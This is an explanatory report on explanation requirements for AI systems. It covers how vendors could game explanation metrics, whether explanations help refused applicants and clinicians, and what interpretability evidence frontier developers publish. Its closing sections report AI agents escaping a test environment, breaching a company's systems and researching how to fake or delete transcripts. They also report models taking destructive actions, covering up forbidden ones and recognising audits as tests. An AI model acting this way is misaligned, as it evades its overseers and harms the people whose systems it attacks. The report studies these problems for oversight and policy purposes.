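| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Saliency | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Lower figures are better, and only those in the same row are comparable. Saliency and KernelSHAP swap places by a margin of about 2%, which a sensible buyer would treat as a tie. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network, goes from first to last by a wide margin. The manipulation didn't always work. On a sample of 100 ordinary photographs, saliency stayed first whichever method the researchers tried to help.

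Developers can also use a metric as a target when they produce explanations. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of 41 metrics, warns that a measure may stop being a reliable check once someone has optimised for it. For example, a regulator worried by the findings of Krishna and colleagues might require two explanation methods to agree, but *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something developers can control when they train the model. Training for agreement may make the model easier to explain, or it may lead both methods to agree on a wrong explanation, and the regulator couldn't tell which from the agreement score alone.

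### Motives and documented conduct

Researchers carried out all of these manipulations in experiments and published their methods. The dishonest banks and vendors in those experiments were imaginary.

Under American credit law, a lender that refused someone because of race would have a motive to send a letter blaming income. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes such a bank and lists other motives for choosing a convenient explanation, such as avoiding blame. Misleading people is a little different from gaming a metric, though, since a lender has no faithfulness score to inflate. When existing rules reward a better number, that number is usually a count or a questionnaire score, as with Canada's 80% mitigation threshold.

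There seems to be no well-known case of a lender, device maker or government supplier tuning an explanation metric to satisfy a rule. This is weak evidence that vendors are honest, because hardly anyone checks and vendors have had no threshold to meet. Bank supervisors may also have seen cases they keep confidential.

The best indication of what a large lender might do comes from Wells Fargo, whose researchers proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons in refusal letters. The bank later applied for a patent on it. As Shanklin and colleagues describe it, the procedure groups related inputs into factors that an applicant can understand and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among the factors and reports those with the largest shares.

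The patent application shows that an honest lender also has to make many of the choices made in the experiments, including the reference profile, the grouping and the number of reasons. Nothing it describes is gaming, and it doesn't show that the bank uses the procedure on customers. Shanklin and colleagues also worked out a faithfulness test that ranks letters of a given length exactly as the procedure does. If lenders could choose their own test, a bank could choose that one, and no other letter of the same length would score higher than the bank's own. The result would look like independent confirmation, even though the test and the procedure contain the same calculation.

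In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution while the test was running. The hidden detector in the experiment by Slack and colleagues works on the same principle. The Volkswagen case shows that a major manufacturer was willing to do this when a binding limit was expensive to meet, though it doesn't show that AI vendors cheat.

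### Fixing the settings in advance

The simplest defence is for the regulator to choose the settings before anyone runs the test. If the rule in the example specified averages, the explanation that ranked b first would fail for every vendor. The regulator would still have to say whose average to use, and averages can describe an applicant who couldn't exist, such as one with 1.4 bankruptcies.

A fixed baseline also doesn't stop a vendor from building a model to suit it. Slack and colleagues designed their method of hiding a model's bias for SHAP's usual baseline, which summarised the population as 10 typical cases. The method worked equally well when they switched to 5 or 15 typical cases, and even better when they replaced the baseline with zeros. So an auditor who changed the baseline without warning might still have missed the bias.

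Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest running every reasonable combination of settings and averaging the ranks. A vendor then gains much less from finding one favorable combination. But the computation required grows quickly, and someone must still decide which combinations are reasonable. The averages can also fail to separate the best methods. Across all four sets of images, the two leading methods had average ranks of 0.29 and 0.31 on a scale where 0 is best, and results varied enough between settings that the difference means little.

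The settings need to include data preparation. Hwang and colleagues recommend that audits cover how a vendor has banded and merged its inputs, because an auditor who receives only prepared data can't see, for example, the exact ages behind age bands. A standard encoding can also split one input, such as occupation, into a dozen yes-or-no columns, each with a small value that is easy to overlook. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) avoids this by reporting one value for each original input.

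### Giving auditors the model

Bordt and colleagues argue that an auditor who can run the model should mostly ignore the vendor's explanations and test the decisions. To find out whether a lender discriminates, for example, the auditor can run applicants it has chosen through the model and compare approval rates across groups. The auditor then doesn't have to decide which explanation is correct.

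It also works well against a hidden detector, provided the auditor uses records of real people. The detector lets the model give unbiased results on artificial records, but the model must discriminate on real ones for the vendor to gain from the bias. An auditor could also keep its methods secret. Slack and colleagues found that models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, although some of those built to fool SHAP also affected LIME.

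Access to the code would also help, since a component that sorts real records from artificial ones is hard to justify. Bordt and colleagues are less hopeful about subtler choices. If a bank has picked the model with the most convenient explanations from several equally accurate ones, the auditor has no obvious grounds for objecting. An audit of the whole model also doesn't explain individual decisions, so it can't replace the letter that gives a refused applicant the reasons.

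### Testing on new cases

An auditor can hold back some cases, so that the vendor has to explain decisions it hasn't seen. This catches explanations that a vendor has fitted too closely to the people who complained. In 2019, Aïvodji and colleagues found that the fidelity of their misleading rules tended to be slightly lower on new people than on the original group.

The drop was too small to rely on. A later paper, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), found that misleading explanations also work for people outside the group they were designed for, and can transfer to other models. If the misleading rules match the model because income and job type are correlated with sex, the same correlations will usually hold among the next thousand applicants. Testing on held-back cases is a good way to detect an explanation fitted only to cases the vendor has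 seen, but it won't detect a misleading pattern that holds throughout the population.

### Using a model that needs no separate explanation

Rudin's remedy, to use inherently interpretable models, removes much of the opportunity for gaming because a lender has no separate explanation method whose settings it can adjust. Bordt and colleagues expect such models to resist manipulation better, but say they know of no research establishing this.

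Even then, a lender can merge categories before the data enters the model, or use a postcode that closely tracks race. With a plain scorecard, the two lawful ways of selecting reasons can still produce different letters.

The auditor also has to know that the company uses the simple model to make its decisions. The program that Aïvodji and colleagues wrote to produce misleading rules is a modified version of CORELS, the method behind the three-rule rival to COMPAS, and its output looks like an honest simple model. But if a company decides by a list of rules, that list will reproduce every automated decision in its records. The misleading list for incomes matched only 90.8% of the decisions, so it can't be the model that made them.

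## Whether required explanations help the people who receive them

A lender or vendor can meet an explanation requirement honestly and still give people something they can't use. In experiments, explanations have often made people more confident or more willing to agree with a model, but seldom made them much better at noticing its mistakes. For refused borrowers, the evidence comes mostly from calculations on loan data, because hardly anyone has run an experiment.

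Whether an explanation is useful depends on its purpose. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) says that American letters refusing credit are meant to expose discrimination, help applicants correct wrong information, and show them how to get approved next time, which researchers call *recourse*. A letter can serve one of these purposes without serving the others. If a credit bureau has mixed up two people's files, the word "bankruptcy" may be enough for the applicant to spot the mistake, but if the bankruptcy is real, the applicant can do little except wait.

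### Refused applicants

Recourse is the easiest purpose to test, because a researcher who has the model can change an applicant's details and run it again. Cheon and colleagues did this with three public sets of loan data. For each refused person, they drew up a list of the four factors that SHAP or LIME ranked highest, as a lender might for a letter. They then checked whether the person could get approved by changing any one of those factors, within limits such as not getting younger. These are the results for logistic regression, a simple and traditional kind of credit model:

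| Data | Refused people who could get approved by changing one factor | SHAP lists that named such a factor | LIME lists that named such a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity loans | 41.0% | 22.7% | 7.3% |
| German loans | 74.2% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| Kaggle consumer credit | 72.4% | 53.2% | 34.5% |

In the FICO data, 77.3% of the SHAP lists named no factor that would have been enough for approval by itself. This makes SHAP look worse than it is, since 36.8% of the refused applicants needed to change at least two factors and 22.2% couldn't get approved whatever they changed. Of those who could succeed with a single change, a little over half got a list that named such a change. Some applicants might also have succeeded by improving all four named factors together, which the test doesn't count. But applicants with no way to get approved received the same kind of list as everyone else,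 and could easily have read it as four things to fix.

A letter can also mislead by naming a factor without saying whether it was too high or too low, as American law allows. Under a more complex model of the Kaggle data, one applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 could have gained approval through a change in income only by earning at least 581 less. Some suppliers already prevent this by building in constraints that let a factor affect the decision in only one direction.

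Cheon and colleagues would instead list the factors that most often lead to approval when changed, and give no list to people whom no single change would help. An American lender couldn't replace its current explanation with this list, because Regulation B requires lenders to give the actual principal reasons, including those the applicant can't change. It could add the new list as a second one, clearly labelled as advice.

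Language models now write some of these explanations, and they too can give a true reason that doesn't help the reader. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing who have assets over the $100,000 limit and also own a suitable home. Either fact bars them. A language model's explanation mentioned only the assets, so a family that brought its assets under the limit would be refused again because of the home.

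Arunkumar V tested 20 language models on seven sets of rules, including those for food assistance and student aid. When several rules independently barred a request, 37% of the explanations that fully stated a true reason cited nothing the person could change to reverse the decision. Checking whether the stated reasons were true detected these failures no better than chance, but a strong language model could find them when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. The best models gave workable explanations in 92% to 99% of such cases, much more often than the rest. No people took part, so the figures don't show what applicants would have understood or done.

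Helping people correct errors is a different task, and Shapley values can make it harder. Shanklin and colleagues imagine a model in which a short credit history and high card utilisation together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley calculation splits the 4 into 2 and 2, so a letter listing the two largest factors names the missed payments and the inquiries. If the utilisation figure is wrong, correcting it would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either named factor would, but the letter gives the applicant no reason to check it.

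Errors in credit reports are common enough for this to matter. Consumer Reports (2021) told Congress that 34% of the volunteers who checked their credit reports for one of its projects found at least one error, and 11% found wrong account information. Volunteers may be more likely than most people to suspect a problem. One of them, Victoria Ross, had a debt of about $1,200 on her report that she had paid off, and faced very high interest rates on a car loan. Her disputes failed until Consumer Reports contacted the credit bureau.

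An applicant who learns of an error may still be unable to get it fixed, even if the refusal letter is clear. American law gives applicants 60 days after a refusal to ask for more detail about the negative information, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*. But RISMedia (2022) reports a CFPB analysis in which the three national credit bureaus said they had given relief in under 2% of the complaints it covered in 2021, down from nearly 25% in 2019.

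Stock reasons make errors harder to find. The sample letter in Fannie Mae's *Adverse Action Form* has a box for applicants whose record of paying on time "was not satisfactory", but it doesn't identify the account or the month. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts discussed explanations under the EU's data protection law, including explanations of how different details would have changed the decision. One expert said that this kind lets consumers check that their data "are entered correctly" but gives only modest insight into the algorithm. An American lender could give applicants much of the same benefit by printing the figure it used beside each reason, such as "eleven inquiries since March".

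The best field experiment on later behaviour concerned credit scores rather than refusal letters. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021) studied more than 400,000 student-loan borrowers, some of whom got messages saying they could look up their score. The messages reduced late payments and raised scores. The web page also gave two reasons for each person's score, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the reasons from that of the score. It also studied existing borrowers rather than refused applicants. There seems to be no comparable trial that randomly varied how specific refusal letters were and followed the recipients' next applications, though a large lender could run one cheaply.

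### Clinicians

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised test of whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants short descriptions of patients with respiratory failure and asked for the cause. According to McKnight's Senior Living, each clinician saw two cases without AI, then three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the X-ray regions behind each prediction.

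University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* puts clinicians' accuracy without AI at about 73%. The standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heatmaps as explanations. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and the heatmaps didn't help clinicians recover the lost accuracy. One biased model predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density instead of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in patients who didn't have it.

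Other studies also find that AI predictions improve accuracy and that explanations add little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were 82.5% accurate without AI, 87.7% with it, and 88.5% when explanations were added, though the last gain could be due to chance. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that AI raised the average accuracy of more than 100 clinicians from 66.2% to 72.3%. Explanations brought no detectable further improvement in accuracy, but they did increase trust and confidence.

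Some results are more favourable. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found a gain, but its participants saw only correct advice, so anything that made them agree more often would have raised their accuracy. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and an explanation makes people 5 percentage points more likely to follow its advice, whether that advice is right or wrong. They get four more cases right and one more wrong. Average accuracy rises even though nobody has become better at spotting errors, and one patient is harmed by a wrong diagnosis they would otherwise not have received.

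Stronger evidence has to come from studies in which the AI's advice is sometimes wrong. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, describes one study in which explanations helped clinicians overall, counting both the right recommendations they accepted and the wrong ones they rejected. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, clinicians using a tool for diagnosing genetic syndromes lost more confidence after wrong predictions when they also saw explanations, as one would hope, but the uncertainty was large. Explanations can sometimes help clinicians reject bad advice, but a regulator couldn't assume that a particular heatmap will.

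### What health-care users say they need

The EU's AI Act requires 12 items in instructions for use so that people can find out about a product. *Transparency in healthcare AI* (Spagnolli, Tolomini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people would know where to look. It surveyed 812 managers, health professionals, patients and IT workers, giving each person two of 24 questions that a user might ask. Participants rated how relevant each question was and chose the section most likely to hold the answer from a list of titles adapted from Article 13.

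On the questions about protection against intruders and about human oversight, 71% of people chose the same section. Only 18% chose the most popular section for the question about whether the device connects to the regional health system. On 16 of the 24 questions, no section drew more than about half the answers. Some questions, such as whether insurers cover the treatment, fall outside the 12 items. A vendor could therefore complete every item and still leave readers searching for information the document was never meant to contain.

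People rated all 24 questions as relevant, but this is weak evidence because few people would call information about a medical device irrelevant. The ranking is more interesting, with data protection first and human oversight second. The Geneva panel similarly ranked human review first. Patients ranked simple explanations of the results fourth, while health professionals ranked them fourteenth. The professionals' ranking is uncertain because there were only 115 of them and only about ten saw each question. Spagnolli and colleagues also didn't test whether people understood what a section said, so a document that did well on their test could still confuse its readers.

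### Officials and auditors

Fewer experiments have tested officials. Most of the relevant experiments use members of the public. The most thorough, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), also tests Rudin's remedy of showing people a simple model. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions. The model's formula used either two or eight inputs, and only some people could see it.

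People who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it better. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people with a hidden eight-input model, although following them more closely would have made their estimates more accurate. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so it gave far too high a price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected that price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

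The remaining two experiments suggest why. When people made their own estimates before seeing the model's, those with a visible formula became better at correcting the model's mistakes. When a note pointed out the unusual apartments, the difference between visible and hidden formulas almost disappeared. Studying the formula had apparently distracted people from the unusual number of bathrooms. An agency could make officials record their own view first and could flag unusual cases for them, and neither remedy requires an explanation of the model. A judge who had used the same three rules for years might do better than someone new to a formula, but nobody in these experiments had that much practice.

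Later experiments with written explanations are mostly discouraging. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people got 37.0% of questions right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also reading explanations, while their confidence rose. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people rely on the AI more, and that much of the increase came when the AI was wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found small gains of 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in how often people followed good advice or overruled bad advice, but no sign that explanations helped them tell good advice from bad.

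Telling officials about a model's general record may work better than explaining single outputs. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which non-experts decided whether to grant parole, with and without AI. Some saw a chart of the AI's overall bias, and their decisions became fairer. The chart is closer to a transparency disclosure than to an explanation of an output. Each person made only eight decisions, so the result may not apply to a parole board with a full caseload.

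Auditors have more time than parole officers and can ask for the model itself, so experiments on rushed users are weak evidence about auditors' work. Auditors also need explanations less if they follow Bordt and colleagues' advice to test the decisions directly.

### Benefits that user experiments miss

The heatmaps that did not help clinicians might have been very useful to a developer. A clinician sees one highlighted collarbone while treating a patient, but a developer who sees bones highlighted in most of fifty images has good reason to suspect that the model is using age. Finding the flaw before release could protect every later patient. Researchers could test this by giving developers the same biased models and measuring how often they find the planted flaw with and without heatmaps.

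An average is also a poor measure of how explanations help people in court. If 999 applicants ignore their letters and one wins a discrimination case by showing that the lender's stated reason was false, an experiment on typical readers would find almost no benefit. A written reason also commits the lender to a position that a court can later compare with its records, though a written reason alone would not have been enough for the Houston teachers.

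Deterrence, one of the two purposes in the 1976 Senate report, doesn't require the applicant to read anything. Shanklin and colleagues note that it mainly works against direct discrimination, such as refusing someone because of race. It also depends on the reasons being true, because there is little to deter a lender that can safely invent an innocent reason. The effect is hard to measure because the duty began for lenders nationwide at the same time, leaving no obvious comparison group. Supporters of explanation rules are right that user experiments don't measure this benefit, but they still need evidence that it exists.

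### Matching the requirement to a test

Each kind of requirement can be tested, but against different purposes:

| Requirement | Purpose | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| A number of reasons for a refusal | Recourse and correcting errors | Change the named factors and rerun the model; put errors in sample files and see whether readers find them |
| A list of items to disclose | Choosing products and deciding where to use them | Give staff the documents for two products and see whether they can find the facts and pick the better one |
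| A risk score that sets duties | Putting the strictest duties on the riskiest systems | Compare the scores with later complaints and overturned decisions |
| A threshold for faithfulness | Finding faults in a model | Plant a flaw and see whether developers or auditors find it more often with explanations that pass |

The dispute over American hospital software lacks a figure for how often staff open a document. That figure wouldn't settle any of these questions, because it doesn't show whether the reader learned anything.

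Justifying a faithfulness threshold by its benefits in clinical care requires a separate trial, which should include wrong predictions as well as right ones. In the Michigan experiment, the heatmaps correctly showed that the biased model relied on bone, so they might well have passed a faithfulness test, but clinicians still made worse diagnoses than they did without the AI.

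## Interpretability evidence for frontier AI and what lawmakers have asked for

Regulators, auditors and outside researchers read a frontier developer's safety report, and they have far more time than a nurse responding to a sepsis alert. They mostly want to know whether the model might do something harmful in a situation nobody has tested. Behavioural tests can't settle this, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Interpretability evidence might help, since researchers can sometimes find things in a model's internal computations that don't appear in its output. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, already publishes some of this evidence. The main bills before the US Congress would all let the government block dangerous models, but they differ over who tests a model, whether it needs approval before release and whether it must meet binding safety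 standards.

### What developers can find inside a model

When a language model processes text, its network produces lists of numbers called *activations*. Many of them come from *neurons*, the network's small units of calculation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that most neurons in a language model respond to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. Activations from such neurons are harder to interpret than they would be if each neuron stood for one concept.

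Researchers therefore look for *features*, combinations of neurons that activate together when a recognisable concept comes up. Anthropic used a method called a sparse autoencoder to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, including one for musical genres that express discontent. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts. If so, 30 million is about 3% of the total.

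A developer could cite a feature as evidence that a model recognises something, such as a dangerous request. It would be much harder to show that a model has no feature for deceiving people if researchers have seen only 3% of its features.

The label on a feature is also a guess until someone changes the feature and observes the effect. When Anthropic's researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations, which supported the label. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's published tests of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports a less predictable result. Strengthening the model's representations of positive emotions made destructive actions more common, while strengthening those of negative emotions made them less common. Someone judging by the labels alone would probably have expected the opposite.

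Features can combine into circuits, which show the steps between a question and an answer. Amodei gives the example of a model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The feature for Dallas activates the one for Texas, and Texas together with "capital" activates Austin. A developer could use a circuit to support a claim about how a model reaches a certain kind of answer. But in 2025 researchers had traced only a small number of circuits, by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

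Interpretability evidence may be more useful for disproving a claim than for proving one. For example, a developer might report that it has trained a model to forget how to attack computer networks, and the model might now fail a quiz on the subject. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined the internals of models trained this way. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the hazardous knowledge instead of removing it, which a quiz alone wouldn't have shown.

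Shone and Dunlap also disagree with the older view of neurons. Their companion study found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once, so single neurons may be easier to interpret than Amodei suggested. Researchers still disagree about what the basic unit of an explanation should be, and legislators might want to know this before they specify a unit in a statute.

### Turning activations into text

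Lists of features still need an expert to read them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. The technical paper, by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explains how it works. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written description. A second copy sees only the description and tries to rebuild the original numbers. The researchers train the two together to reduce the

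reconstruction error = difference between the original activation and the rebuilt one

A description that leaves out something important should make the rebuilding worse, so the first copy learns to put useful information into its text. The descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models tested.

But a low error doesn't prove that every word is true. If the description is "the user is a nurse in Ohio" and the second copy uses "nurse" but ignores "in Ohio", the first copy could have made up "in Ohio" without raising the error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training explicitly rewards faithfulness. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a related tool that Anthropic used on Mythos Preview could make things up, so researchers counted a concept as solid evidence only when it kept appearing at different points in the text.

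Such a tool best supports claims that a model represented something internally but didn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used theirs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model represented a situation as a test without stating this in its output. They checked these findings by other methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents searching for a flaw that researchers had deliberately put into a model, and these agents did better than agents using the comparison methods.

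### Detectors and written reasoning

A developer that knows what it is worried about can train a *detector*, a small program that estimates from a model's activations whether, for example, the model is helping someone write malware. The detector learns from examples that people have labelled. Shone and Dunlap tried to avoid the need for labels by picking out single neurons instead. These neurons were generally better than a keyword search at spotting harmful text, but usually worse than a trained detector.

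In a safety report, a detector could support the claim that the developer would probably have noticed a certain problem if it had occurred. To judge that claim, readers need to know how many real cases the detector misses, and the number of alarms is of little use. During the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic monitored features for deception, distress and *reward hacking* (getting a good grade without doing the task properly), as *Section 4b* of the same summary describes. The system flagged transcripts by percentile. If the cut-off for a feature is the 99th percentile, the system will flag one transcript in a hundred however well or badly the model behaves, so the evidence is what reviewers found when they read the flagged transcripts.

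Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called the *chain of thought*, which anyone can read without special tools. Because this text is output, not a record of the model's internal computations, a developer can use it to claim only that the model wrote nothing suspicious.

A serious incident in July 2026 showed how useful and how limited a model's written reasoning can be. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its system for monitoring written reasoning, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

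But the agents had also researched extensively how to fake or delete their transcripts, because they believed a scorer would read them. The evaluation group METR investigated the incident with Redwood Research, a safety organisation. METR found successful small-scale tampering in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and couldn't rule out better attempts it had missed.

Written reasoning may become less informative even if nobody tampers with it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

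### Test awareness in a system card

Developers usually publish a *system card* with a new model, a long document about its abilities, tests and risks. Anthropic's cards now include what it calls white-box analysis, in which researchers examine the model's internals, and the card for Mythos Preview gave this work its own section. (Engineers also use "white-box" for simple models, which these are not.) In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes still took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internals indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. That finding makes it less likely that the model innocently misunderstood, which its actions alone could not have shown.

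A result in the card for Mythos 5.2 shows both the value of such evidence and how hard it is to use. Anthropic ran automated audits that put the model in situations designed to bring out bad behaviour. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10 for *evaluation awareness*. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence connected the model's belief that it was being tested to a specific choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three other recent Claude models.

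The model was right that these were tests, which makes it unclear how much we can conclude from its good behaviour in them. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, credits the company with trying to measure the awareness, but objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how it changed the model's behaviour, in direction or size.

A hypothetical example shows why the direction matters. Suppose the model misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 audit transcripts, an overall rate of 1%, and 430 of the 1,000 show strong test awareness. If all ten cases are among the other 570, the rate when the model doesn't strongly suspect a test is about 1.8%, nearly twice the overall rate. But the model may instead behave worse when it thinks nothing is real, and if eight of the ten cases are among the 430, the rate in the other 570 is only 0.35%. The published 43% is equally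 consistent with both possibilities.

Even a full breakdown of the transcripts wouldn't fully settle the question, because the situations that look most like tests may differ in other ways, such as by being more extreme. A better method is to suppress the model's internal signs of test awareness and run the same situation again. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes experiments of this kind that Anthropic did on Mythos Preview. The remaining difficulty is to suppress the awareness without disturbing anything else that affects the model's behaviour.

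The 43% measures a property of the model, not faithfulness, and it is only as reliable as the tools and the judge that produced it. It isn't a metric requirement, because no rule sets a limit for it.

A figure like this could still matter a good deal in a company's safety argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August before the release of Mythos 5.2, divides that argument into numbered claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developer didn't intend) is very unlikely to exist unnoticed. The claim rests partly on the company's alignment assessment, and the report lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes. Better evidence about evaluation awareness could therefore either weaken or strengthen the claim.

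Almost all of these examples come from one developer. They show what a company with a large interpretability team can publish voluntarily, but may be a poor guide to what its competitors could produce.

### What researchers trust so far

In 2025, Amodei wanted an "MRI for AI", a scan that would probably reveal a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He said he would bet strongly on reaching this within five to ten years, and he set Anthropic the nearer goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

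Lindsey's account from December 2026 is more guarded. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break networks into understandable parts and work out how the parts fit together, but a complete explanation has proved difficult. The team now gives priority to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey also considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect activations directly, since a model's written reasoning may become a poorer guide to its internal reasoning. It would be risky to rely on methods that still need this work as the main safeguard.

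The team also investigates misbehaviour after the fact. Claude models have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up things they weren't allowed to do, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. This is easier than monitoring in one respect, because investigators already know which transcript to examine and don't have to find it among millions.

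A year earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards practical problems on which they can measure progress, a change Smith and colleagues describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Henry quotes their view that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours". These behaviours involve large models acting over many steps in complicated environments, as happened in the Hugging Face breach.

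So two of the leading teams have become less ambitious about fully explaining a network and more ambitious about building tools that catch particular problems. A regulator today could reasonably expect a developer to show what its monitors detected and how often they miss problems, but developers cannot yet prove that a model contains nothing dangerous.

### What the laws and bills ask for

Amodei thought it made no sense to require companies to scan their models, "at least at this stage", because it wasn't clear what a law should tell them to do. He supported a lighter rule requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. A company that didn't use interpretability could comply with this rule by saying so.

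Anthropic had suggested that California pursue disclosure of safety practices, and the state's frontier law, SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of how they assessed its catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also relies on published safety plans and reports of serious incidents. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they meet the AI Act's duties for such models. Signatories with the most capable models commit to assessing systemic risks and reporting the results to the European Commission's AI Office.

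A developer can report a risk assessment without examining the model's internals. Suppose one developer concludes that its model is unlikely to deceive people because it didn't do so in 10,000 test conversations. Another runs the same conversations, also reads the model's activations, and finds that the model internally represented a third of them as tests. Both can summarise a risk assessment, but the first developer's summary will look more reassuring. A legislator who wanted evidence from inside the model would have to ask for it explicitly.

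The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treated interpretability as a research problem and recommended a government research programme on it, led by DARPA, the defence research agency. Some proposals would go further than the 2025 memo on federal purchases of language models and have agencies favour interpretable AI when they buy. But it is hard to tell which of two frontier models is more interpretable. Both would probably get a low grade on VDE's scale from A to G, so the preference would seldom change which model an agency bought.

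By December 2026 Congress had three substantial bills on frontier AI to consider. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, a system of evaluations and a power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe the main differences:

| Bill | Who would test the models | Control over release |
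|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators placed inside the companies | Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block them |

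Their comparison doesn't mention interpretability. A short news article could easily leave out a clause, so the omission is weak evidence about the bills' wording.

The SAFE draft would leave much to standards that officials wrote after it passed, which could include one for monitoring a model's internal activity. The draft would also let the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". A regulator might decide that oversight isn't meaningful if people can read only the model's written output, though a company would probably dispute that.

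The evidence also depends on who does the testing, because an evaluator who can only send a model questions cannot examine its activations. Government staff working inside a company would be better placed to get that access, but they would also need the expertise to use it. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, who will also be unable to examine activations if they can see only the model's answers.

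Most of the SAFE draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Anthropic's interpretability team substantially changed its priorities in less time, so any method named in the draft could be out of date before the requirement took effect.

### Requiring the evidence now or waiting

Amodei is the most prominent advocate of waiting before imposing a mandate. A mandate would bind his own company, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the technical record since 2025 mostly supports him. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since moved away from research that maps their models' features and circuits. If Congress had required those maps in 2025, developers would have had to keep producing them for the regulator while their researchers worked on something more useful.

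However, one of his reasons has become weaker since 2025, when it was hard to say what a law should require. A legislator could now point to the Mythos 5.2 card and ask every developer for the share of its safety tests in which the model's internals showed test awareness, and for the effect of that awareness on the model's behaviour. Two competent teams might still get different answers from the same model.

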